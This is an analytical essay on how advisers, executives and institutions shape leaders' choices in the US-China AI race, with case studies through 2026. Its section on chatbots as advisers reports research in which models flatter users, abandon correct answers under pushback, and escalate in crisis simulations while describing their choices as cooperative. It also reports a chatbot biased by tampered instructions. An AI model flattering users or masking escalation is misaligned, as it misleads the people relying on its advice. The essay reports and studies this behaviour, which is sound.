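The aides who could hide a leader's illness also decide much of what a healthy leader hears. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) note in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* that by the mid-1960s American ambassadors were cabling 400,000 words a day. Someone had to choose the few pages that President Lyndon Johnson would read.

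Adviser capture occurs when a person or group steers a leader's decisions by controlling what the leader hears. Replacing an adviser could then affect an AI race more than replacing the leader would.

### Access, bad news and options

The simplest way to steer a leader is to control who meets with them. Edith Wilson did this while her husband, Woodrow Wilson, was ill, and H. R. Haldeman did it for Richard Nixon, who was healthy. Officials complained that Haldeman and another aide, John Ehrlichman, had built a "Berlin Wall" around Nixon, but Nixon disliked meetings and wanted his aides to keep people away.

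Advisers can also hold back bad news. In August 1964 Johnson and his advisers spent hours trying to work out whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer for a second time. Johnson ordered air strikes that night, and within days Congress gave him the authority he later used to fight the Vietnam War. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that there had been no second attack. He found that the agency's staff had passed on the intercepts that seemed to show one and left out most of the rest.

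Filtering does the most damage when the leader doesn't know about it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a national AI project has a serious safety problem. If an adviser reports such problems 90 per cent of the time and the president hears nothing, the chance of a problem falls to about 4 per cent. If the adviser reports them only 20 per cent of the time, the chance after hearing nothing is still about 26 per cent. A president who hears nothing and wrongly believes the adviser reports 90 per cent of problems, rather than 20 per cent, will underestimate the chance of a problem about sixfold.

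Even when advisers can't hide the facts from a leader, they can choose which options to present. In 2009 the army gave Barack Obama three main options for reinforcing Afghanistan: sending 85,000 troops, 40,000 or about 10,000. Obama complained that only the middle one was a real option, according to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), and sent 30,000.

Advisers also help define the problem. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". A president who accepts that comparison is likely to think about catching up or staying ahead, and less likely to think about a treaty.

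An adviser's job affects how certain the advice sounds. Schub argues in *Informing the Leader* that governments can often observe a rival's weapons and bases but find its politics much harder to read, so military advisers tend to express less doubt. Advice about AI could have the same bias. Officials can estimate how many chips China has much more easily than they can judge whether Xi would keep a promise to stop training new models.

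### Why a frightened ruler hires worse advisers

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) why a ruler who fears betrayal may choose a mediocre chief minister, or vizier. An able vizier is better at judging how strong the ruler's enemies are, which is useful to the ruler but also helps the vizier pick the right moment to betray him.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, half of all plots are strong and half are weak. If the vizier joins, a strong plot succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 10 per cent. He gets a reward if he joins a plot that succeeds and dies if he joins one that fails, and he thinks dying is twice as bad as the reward is good. He will therefore join only if the chance of success is above two-thirds.

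A mediocre vizier can't tell strong plots from weak ones, so he assumes each has the average 45 per cent chance of success and stays loyal. An able one recognises the strong plots and joins them, which gives each new plot a 40 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler. If the ruler were so secure that even strong plots succeeded only half the time, the able vizier would stay loyal too. Appointing able ministers is therefore safe for secure rulers but often too risky for vulnerable ones.

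In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression makes the problem worse over time. It reduces the threat to the ruler but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he puts even more weight on loyalty. His advisers become less competent and his decisions get worse.

Before the German invasion of 1941, Stalin had several chiefs of Soviet military intelligence shot. In March 1941 its new head, Filipp Golikov, told him that reports of an attack that spring were probably disinformation. Stalin already believed this, so Golikov may have been repeating Stalin's opinion back to him.

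Xi Jinping's purges could have a similar effect on the officials around him. AI scientists threaten him less than generals do because they have no troops, so he can probably safely employ very good ones. But he would still hear much of what they know through officials who have good reason to avoid contradicting him.

### How insiders constrain a president

US presidents have little reason to fear a coup, but their advisers can leak, resign or criticise them in public. Elizabeth Saunders argues in Brookings' *The Insiders' Game* (2024), the transcript of a talk about her book of the same name, that a president deciding on war has to satisfy these insiders first, along with generals and members of Congress. Voters get a say only every two or four years, and they rarely vote on foreign policy. Insiders see the president all the time, and he can bargain with them over jobs and policies.

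Saunders thinks this bargaining makes war more likely, even though insiders often disagree about going to war. Democratic presidents fear looking weak, so they appoint hawks and then have to listen to them. She calls this the "doves' curse" and cites Obama as one example. In a review of the book, Burrows (2025) says Obama opposed any large troop increase in Afghanistan but compromised because he feared opposition from the military.

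Republican presidents can win over doubters with smaller concessions, such as promising to ask Congress or the United Nations first. Other politicians' ambition can also help a president. Saunders said on Democracy Paradox's podcast *The Last Episode* (2024) that in 2002 several leading Democrats were trying to negotiate limits on George W. Bush's authority to attack Iraq. Dick Gephardt, the House Democratic leader, wanted to run for president and made a separate deal with Bush without them.

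A president can overrule insiders if he accepts the political consequences. Joe Biden did so in 2021, when he withdrew US troops from Afghanistan against the advice of senior generals.

Saunders's theory is about war, but it could apply to an AI slowdown. A president who wanted to slow down would need support from people known for being tough on China, and they could demand a lot in return. A president who wanted to race might satisfy the doubters by promising more safety testing.

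### How the design of advice affects mistakes

Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, asks why some leaders start international crises that go badly for them. He thinks the answer depends heavily on how officials are allowed to share information with the leader and with one another. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, reviews his three main designs and the cases he uses:

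| Design | How the leader gets advice | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officials advise together and check one another's claims | Eisenhower in the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis; India in its 2001–2002 crisis with Pakistan |
| Siloed | Each agency reports to the leader separately | Pakistan before the 1999 Kargil war with India; Johnson's "Tuesday lunches" on Vietnam |
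| Fragmented | The leader shuts the agencies out of decisions | Mao in the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union; Nehru before India's 1962 war with China |

Jost collected data on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Leaders with integrated institutions achieved their goals in crises more often than other leaders, and the design of these institutions was a better predictor of success than whether the country was a democracy. When Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved the army's Kargil plan, he had no body that could properly test what the generals told him.

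Leaders often avoid the integrated design because well-informed officials who talk to one another can embarrass a leader or help to remove him. Jost thinks many leaders knowingly accept worse information in exchange for political safety.

Mastro objects that officials may not have the right information either, and that a leader can misread good advice. Leaders also choose the design, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A reckless leader might shut out his officials and also start foolish crises, in which case his recklessness would have caused both.

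Mastro thinks Trump seems to be creating fragmented institutions. In May 2025 the White House put dozens of National Security Council staff on leave while Marco Rubio was serving as both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. In China, Xi governs through siloed institutions, according to *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, ChinaTalk's interview with Jost. Each agency could then give him its own account of the AI race without having to defend it in front of the others.

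### When advisers only reflect the leader

Leaders choose their advisers and can usually dismiss them, so what looks like capture by advisers may be the leader's own preference. Johnson kept his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation, so if Johnson then heard mostly from hawks, that was his own doing. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) also points out that leaders design the process that limits their advisers' influence.

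Even an adviser who disagrees with the leader may have been chosen to serve the leader's purposes. Malis (2023), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, uses a mathematical model to show that a leader might pick a hawkish adviser to deter a rival, as long as the rival believes the leader will follow the advice. Data from 51 democracies between 1966 and 2018 fit part of this theory. Leaders of dovish parties were more likely to appoint hawkish defence ministers than leaders of hawkish parties were to appoint dovish ones.

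To separate the two influences, Jost and colleagues compared meetings held under the same president. They collected records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used details such as party and military service to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was, basing the estimates on surveys of foreign policy experts with similar backgrounds.

Presidents asked for advice in about a third of their remarks, and 64 per cent of a sample of meetings included some disagreement. The more that hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to make a confrontational decision. The comparison holds the president constant, so his general outlook can't explain this. But he may have invited more hawks when he had already decided to be tough, or when a crisis required generals to attend.

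Other evidence could help to tell capture from preference:

| Evidence | If advisers are steering | If advisers reflect the leader |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser dies or falls ill | Policy changes under the same leader | Policy stays the same |
| The leader learns what an adviser left out | The leader reverses the decision or fires the adviser | The leader shrugs |
| The leader's views before the appointment | Different from the later policy | Much the same as the later policy |

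The first kind of evidence is the best but hard to find. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's hard-line secretary of state, resigned in April 1959 because he had cancer, and that September Nikita Khrushchev became the first Soviet leader to visit the United States. But Dulles's departure may not explain the visit, because Eisenhower was also trying to calm a crisis over Berlin, and the American diplomat who delivered the invitation failed to make its conditions clear.

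### How the race story reached Washington

People who had something to gain helped spread the belief that the United States is in an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the belief to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

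In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. *Wired* traced the chip controls of October 2022 to a small group of officials linked to one think tank. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked for the commission. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes, had funded the think tank. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses.

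Trump's advisers came from a different circle. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became White House "AI czar". Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, and Michael Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, a company with military contracts. They still saw AI as a race but defined winning differently. Biden's advisers wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first, which is a reason to keep chips from China. Sacks said in 2025 that he would define winning as the whole world using American technology (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*). That goal is a reason to sell chips to China.

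Axios described the need to beat China as a rare belief that Trump and Biden shared. Their advisers may therefore have had more influence over how the US raced than over the decision to race. But new advisers came in with the new president, so it is hard to tell whether he or they changed the policy.

Advisers also decide which facts about China a president hears. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its latest five-year plan mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI. An adviser could make the race look more certain by leaving out these plans, or less certain by leaving out that the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want to build AGI.

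### Who has the two leaders' ears

Many technology executives have had access to Trump. His inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Altman. Donations can buy access to the president, but they don't show that he changed his mind.

An adviser with close access to a leader can still have little influence. Elon Musk was one of Trump's closest allies in January 2025, when Trump announced Stargate, a huge data-centre project led by Musk's rival OpenAI. Musk publicly attacked the project within a day, but it went ahead.

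Sacks's influence is better documented. He and two other officials signed the introduction to the administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025. That December, an executive order against state AI laws gave him a formal role in drafting a federal law to replace them.

An adviser can write a policy without having persuaded the president to adopt it. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to revoke Biden's main executive order on AI, five months before Trump appointed Sacks. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and Sacks praised the decision. The timing suggests that Trump chose an adviser who already agreed with him, although Sacks had held a fundraiser for him in June 2024 and could have influenced him then.

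The clearest evidence that company heads changed Trump's mind comes from October 2025, when he called off a planned deployment of federal agents to San Francisco and wrote that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, among others, had called him about it. That decision was unrelated to AI. Chip exports would be a more important test of Huang's influence, since Nvidia profits from them.

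Much less is known about who advises Xi. The Politburo held study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025, with lectures by the computer scientists Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning. In February 2025 Xi met business leaders, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. These events were public and carefully staged, so they show whom the party wanted people to see with Xi, but not necessarily whose advice he takes.

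The party's General Office may matter more, because it manages the leaders' schedules and the documents they receive. Its director could filter what Xi reads, but in 2023 Xi gave the job to Cai Qi, who had worked with him since both were provincial officials decades earlier. No public record shows Cai changing a decision on AI.

### Chatbots as advisers

A leader who distrusts his officials can now ask a chatbot instead. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. Public evidence is too limited to say whether Trump or Xi does the same.

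A chatbot can flatter a leader even though it has no job to lose. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants often gave answers that matched the user's views, and sometimes abandoned correct answers when the user challenged them. One cause was that developers trained the models on ratings from people, who sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a true one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

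Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and trusted that model more. A leader could respond the same way and come to prefer the chatbot to officials who disagree with him.

The wording of a question can also change a model's advice. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models choices with the same average payoff but described them as either chances to gain or ways to avoid a loss. In a border dispute scenario, the models chose to match the rival's military moves 75 per cent of the time when the question described losses and 32 per cent when it described gains. The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the same kind of choice as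 pure mathematics. An aide who types the question could therefore influence the answer without withholding any facts.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues tested six newer models on four simulated crises that students had also played. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. The students' choices weren't necessarily better, but a leader should be careful about assuming that a model will keep reasoning like a person as a crisis develops.

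All six models chose more severe actions in the second round but still explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. The students escalated too, though more moderately than some of the models. A leader who read only the explanations might not notice how much more confrontational the advice had become.

The company that runs a chatbot can change the advice it gives, and so can the company's employees. In May 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. His company xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed because the answers were so strange, but a president might not notice a slight bias in favour of selling chips or against a treaty.

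Chatbots could also weaken the checks that Jost values in integrated institutions. Suppose three advisers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a danger. If they work independently, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they all repeat the answer of one model with the same 20 per cent chance of missing it, all three will miss it 20 per cent of the time. Asking models from several companies would help, because the six that Solopova and colleagues tested often disagreed.

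## How much of the US-China AI race the two leaders have decided themselves

Donald Trump's decisions to allow AI chip sales to China are the best evidence so far that one leader has changed the AI race. Most other major decisions by Trump, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had wide support among officials, and a likely replacement would probably have made them too, though perhaps at a different time.

The table below gives answers to the same four questions for each of ten decisions. The answers about replacements are judgements. For a US president, the replacement is the vice-president or the candidate who lost the election, and for Xi it is another senior party official of his generation. "Compute" means the computing power available for AI.

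| Decision | Who proposed it? | Did the leader overrule others? | Would a likely replacement have done it? | Effect on compute, pace or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's national AI plan, 2017 | Scientists and ministries | No sign of it | Almost certainly | Pace: more public money for AI |
| China's crackdown on technology firms, from 2020 | Regulators, and apparently Xi | Possibly | Probably, but less abruptly | Pace: scared investors, with no clear effect on AI models |
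| US chip controls, 2022 | Biden's officials | Only the chip companies | Yes | Compute: less for China, with gaps |
| Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip stopped, then allowed, 2025 | Officials wanted to stop them; Nvidia wanted to sell | Yes | Unclear | Compute: a little more for China |
| Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip allowed, December 2025 | Nvidia | Yes | Probably not | Compute: potentially much more for China |
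| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Officials and outside experts | No sign of it | Yes | Risk: slightly lower if both sides use the channel |
| Accord with six AI companies, September 2026 | The White House | Unclear | Something similar or stricter | Risk: too early to tell |
| Order renaming AI "super intelligence", September 2026 | Trump | Nobody needed overruling | No | None |
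| Rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Treasury, other departments and Congress | Yes, after months of delay | Yes, probably sooner | Compute: potentially much less for China |
| Xi's calls for human control of AI | Chinese officials and experts | No | Yes | None visible yet |

### The chip controls that Trump kept

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines that make them. Earlier presidents had also restricted China's access to chip technology. In 2015 Barack Obama's Commerce Department refused to let Intel supply chips for a Chinese supercomputer. During his first term, Trump cut off Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, from chips made with American technology, and his officials pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines.

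If Kamala Harris had replaced Biden in 2022, she would have had the same officials and probably the same policy. It is harder to say what a re-elected Trump would have done, because he had once given up a similar restriction as a favour to Xi. In April 2018 his Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm. A month later Trump announced that he and Xi were working to save the company, and the department lifted the ban that July.

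Trump kept the main controls when he returned to office in 2025. Presidents of both parties have supported them, and no serious presidential candidate has campaigned to abolish them, so they seem to depend little on who is president.

How well the controls worked depended on technical details that presidents rarely deal with. The 2022 rule covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed down the data connection and sold the modified chip in China as the H800, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Biden's officials extended the rule to cover the H800 in 2023.

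Nobody knows how far behind China would be without the controls. According to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), US officials usually put Chinese models a few months behind American ones, and the Commerce Department put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

### The reversals on Nvidia's chips

Trump has changed his policy on weaker chips several times:

| Date | What happened |
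|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with Biden's rules, and sales stop |
| July 2025 | Nvidia announces that the administration has promised to grant licences |
| August 2025 | Trump confirms a deal in which Nvidia pays the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales |
| October 2025 | Trump meets Xi in South Korea but does not offer him Blackwell, Nvidia's best type of chip |
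| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 in return for 25 per cent |

Trump agreed to sell China the H200, a chip more than six times as powerful, by the measure used in American export rules, as the H20 his officials had blocked eight months earlier. The rules multiply the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. From 2023, chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence.

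Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for the sales and met Trump shortly before both the July and the December decisions. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also supported selling some chips, arguing that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, advised Trump against offering Blackwell chips in October 2025. Trump took their advice on Blackwell but sided with Huang on the H200.

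The H20 decision has a good structural explanation. China had restricted exports of rare earths, which American companies need for magnets in cars and weapons, and Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 was part of a deal to get the magnets. Another president might have made the same trade without asking for a share of the revenue. Trump said he had wanted 20 per cent and that Huang had talked him down to 15.

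The rare-earths explanation is weaker for the H200, because Trump and Xi had already agreed a trade truce in October. Biden's officials had stopped sales of a comparable chip, the H800, in 2023, and H200 sales faced strong opposition in Congress. Harris, or another Republican such as Rubio, would probably have refused to allow them. This is the clearest case of a decision that depended on who was president and could have changed the race.

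Its effect is harder to judge, because Beijing also restricts imports of American chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying even the H20.

Trump's officials have described his policy in ways that are hard to reconcile. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump had "made it very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). But 11 months earlier, Trump had approved the sale of the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 and more memory.

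### The rule that waited for a scandal

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote access. FDD Action, a group that favours tougher policy towards China, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) and called the gap a dangerous loophole. Bessent said his department, State, Defense and the trade representative had wanted for months to restrict Megaspeed, a company in Singapore.

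Trump seems to have agreed with them. According to sources cited in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), Trump approved curbs on the chip sales three times while Lutnick stalled. Huang then resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China. Megaspeed has denied illegally sending chips to China.

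The Commerce Department released the new rule three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, though departments rarely credit others with writing their rules. The rule is 132 pages long (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), so officials had probably drafted much of it before the scandal.

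A US rule now requires data centres to have a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

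The delay could have mattered a great deal. Lawmakers from both parties have questioned Lutnick about his department's approval of $4 billion in chip sales to Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Commerce has the pen’* (2026). If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of a server, $4 billion would buy about 100,000 chips. The rule could also have a large effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November Business Times article, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely.

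If the leaks are accurate, a cabinet secretary delayed a policy that the president had approved. But Bessent and Lutnick were blaming each other's departments, and the leaks suited Lutnick's opponents. Trump could also have dismissed Lutnick or given the job to the Treasury earlier. He approved the policy three times but let it stall, so he may not have wanted it very much.

### A plan, a crackdown and a slogan in China

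Almost any Chinese leader would have approved the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan aimed to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Chinese engineers had been urging the government to start a national AI programme since about 2015, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had recently beaten the world's best players at Go, a game with a long history in China. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had backed a similar 15-year plan for science and technology in 2006.

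The crackdown on technology companies depended more on Xi. In November 2020 regulators halted a share sale by the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the world's largest, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi made the decision himself. Regulators later fined Alibaba, Ma's other company, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) and investigated several other firms.

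Some kind of crackdown was likely under any leader. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans and kept only about 2 per cent on its own books, which would worry regulators anywhere. American authorities also sued Google and Facebook for abusing their market power within weeks of Ant's cancelled share sale. Those cases took years in court, whereas Chinese regulators stopped Ant's sale two days before trading was due to begin.

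It is unclear how much Xi's crackdown on technology companies slowed Chinese AI. It frightened investors, but Alibaba went on to develop some of the world's most widely used open models. Xi later wanted these companies' help, and Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma was among the business leaders he met in February 2025.

Xi's calls for human control of AI are much less personal. In 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for keeping AI under human control at all times. The same idea appeared in the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi announced in October 2023. When he repeated it in Washington in September 2026, he was using official language that another Chinese leader would probably have used too.

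China requires companies to label AI-generated content and has rules on algorithms and training data. But none of Xi's statements gives a test for whether an AI system is under human control or specifies what a company must do if it isn't.

### Trump's accord and a new name for AI

In mid-September 2026, Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation as a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president, AsiaOne reported. On 29 September, he met the heads of several of those companies at the White House and had them sign a safety accord.

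OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's one-page AI "constitution". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start".

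The accord may still change what companies do. Reuters reported on 3 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord's effect will depend more on what those auditors can inspect and publish than on its wording.

A different president would probably have wanted something similar. Biden got voluntary safety promises from AI companies in 2023, including all of Trump's six signatories except xAI. Biden then ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, a requirement that Trump cancelled. Harris had publicly argued that voluntary promises were not enough, so she might well have kept the requirement.

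If Vice-President JD Vance had been president, he would probably have done much the same as Trump. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vice-presidents are expected to praise the president's policy, but Vance had already warned against over-regulating AI as a senator, before Trump chose him.

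Trump also signed an executive order that day making "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order is probably the most personal decision in the record, since it is hard to imagine another politician signing it, but it changed nothing about the technology.

### Three summits and two sets of accounts

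In 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May they agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to China's foreign ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

It is hard to tell which side wanted the talks more. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026), but they had an obvious reason to make the Americans look worried.

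On the day of the September meeting, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). Xi sounded different in public that day, saying the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

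Xi and Trump may have disagreed less than this suggests. Xi didn't propose limiting training or inspecting anyone's data centres, so he could have wanted to sound more responsible than Trump without changing how AI was developed.

The governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed:

| Subject | The White House's account | China's account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet next by November | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet next in November |
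| Emergencies | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name | Both sides agree to call the technology "super intelligence" | No mention of this, and "AI" throughout |

The accounts match on the talks and the channel, so both governments probably agreed to them. They are less likely to have agreed to the new name. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items.

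Trump's officials did much of the work on the channel. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on it in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Security experts in both countries had also been asking for such a channel. It was consistent with Trump's wish to leave AI alone because it does not limit what anyone can build.

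The channel could still be useful if, for example, an AI system attacked a military network and neither government knew whether the other had ordered it. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The channel would also work only if the other side answered, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

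The November meeting produced even less in writing. Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but did not describe them, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gave the phrase as "minimum guardrails". China repeated in its account that AI should stay under human control. At about the same time, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

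Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Being "involved" could mean approving every strike, or only approving a set of rules months earlier and letting AI carry out strikes under them.

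In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The 2026 promise, as Bessent described it, covers far more weapons. But he described it in a television interview, so a government that wanted to ignore the promise could dispute his account.

The remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump went ahead with both the rule and the meeting, and Xi attended even though he could have cancelled in protest. Neither leader seems to have treated safety talks as a reason to stop competing.

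### How long the change of president lasted

In three areas, Trump dropped or neglected something Biden had done and later adopted a version of it:

| Policy | Under Biden | Trump's first response | Trump's later version | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for AI chips sold to countries such as Malaysia | Rule issued in January 2025 | Scrapped in May 2025, before companies had to comply | November 2026 | 18 months |
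| Safety promises from companies | July 2023, followed by an order | Revoked the order in January 2025 | September 2026 | 20 months |
| AI talks with China | Geneva, May 2024 | None after he took office in January 2025 | September 2026 | 20 months |

The later versions differ from the earlier ones. Biden's chip rule, for example, covered most of the world, while Trump's added licences for five countries. But the similarities suggest that pressure from rivals, accidents and Congress pushed two very different presidents in the same direction. Jervis noticed something similar in foreign policy after the Cold War.

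That supports the structural view, but a delay can matter too. If China is three to eight months behind the United States, an 18-month delay is at least twice as long as that gap. A president who takes that long to reach the usual policy has little effect on a long rivalry, but the delay could be decisive in a short race.

The comparison is also imperfect because conditions changed between the two presidencies. By 2026, AI models were far more capable, and companies had just had what Basu called the most alarming run of safety failures yet. A President Harris might have responded by going well beyond Biden's policies, which would make Trump's effect larger than the table suggests. But the talks might have achieved little under her too. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva meeting as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical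 experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

### What neither leader decided

Company spending rose under both Biden and Trump. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta increased their combined capital spending by more than half in 2024, Biden's last full year, and again by more than half in 2025, the first year of Trump's second term. Much of the money went on data centres. Government policy on energy, taxes and chips affected what the companies built, but they spent mainly because they feared losing to one another.

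The most direct attempts to slow the race also came from companies. In September 2026, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic and Sam Altman cut back AI development at OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That month Trump argued the opposite, telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The two companies could slow down without his permission, but Amodei worried that Chinese companies might pull ahead, and only governments could do much about that.

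Researchers are responsible for most of the technical progress, including some that their own governments may not have planned. In September the US government accused six Chinese companies of improperly copying American models through distillation, or training a model on the output of a better one. American officials said the companies had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness, which is a much weaker claim than saying Xi ordered it. The Chinese embassy called the accusations baseless.

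Congress has been harder for Trump to control since the Democrats won November's midterm elections. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous AI models. None is law, and Trump could veto any of them. But he can't choose what the new Congress investigates when it meets in January, and the chip sales are an obvious subject.

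### Records that would settle the doubtful cases

The 2017 plan, the 2022 chip controls, the AI talks and Xi's language about human control look structural. The H200 sales and the new name for AI look personal. For the others, and to confirm the verdict on the H200, historians would need documents that are still secret:

| Decision | Most useful record | Evidence that it was personal | Evidence that it wasn't |
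|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales | Notes of the 2025 trade talks | Trump offered the chips before China asked | China demanded them in return for rare earths |
| H200 sales | Departments' advice before December 2025 | Most advised against the sales | Most recommended them |
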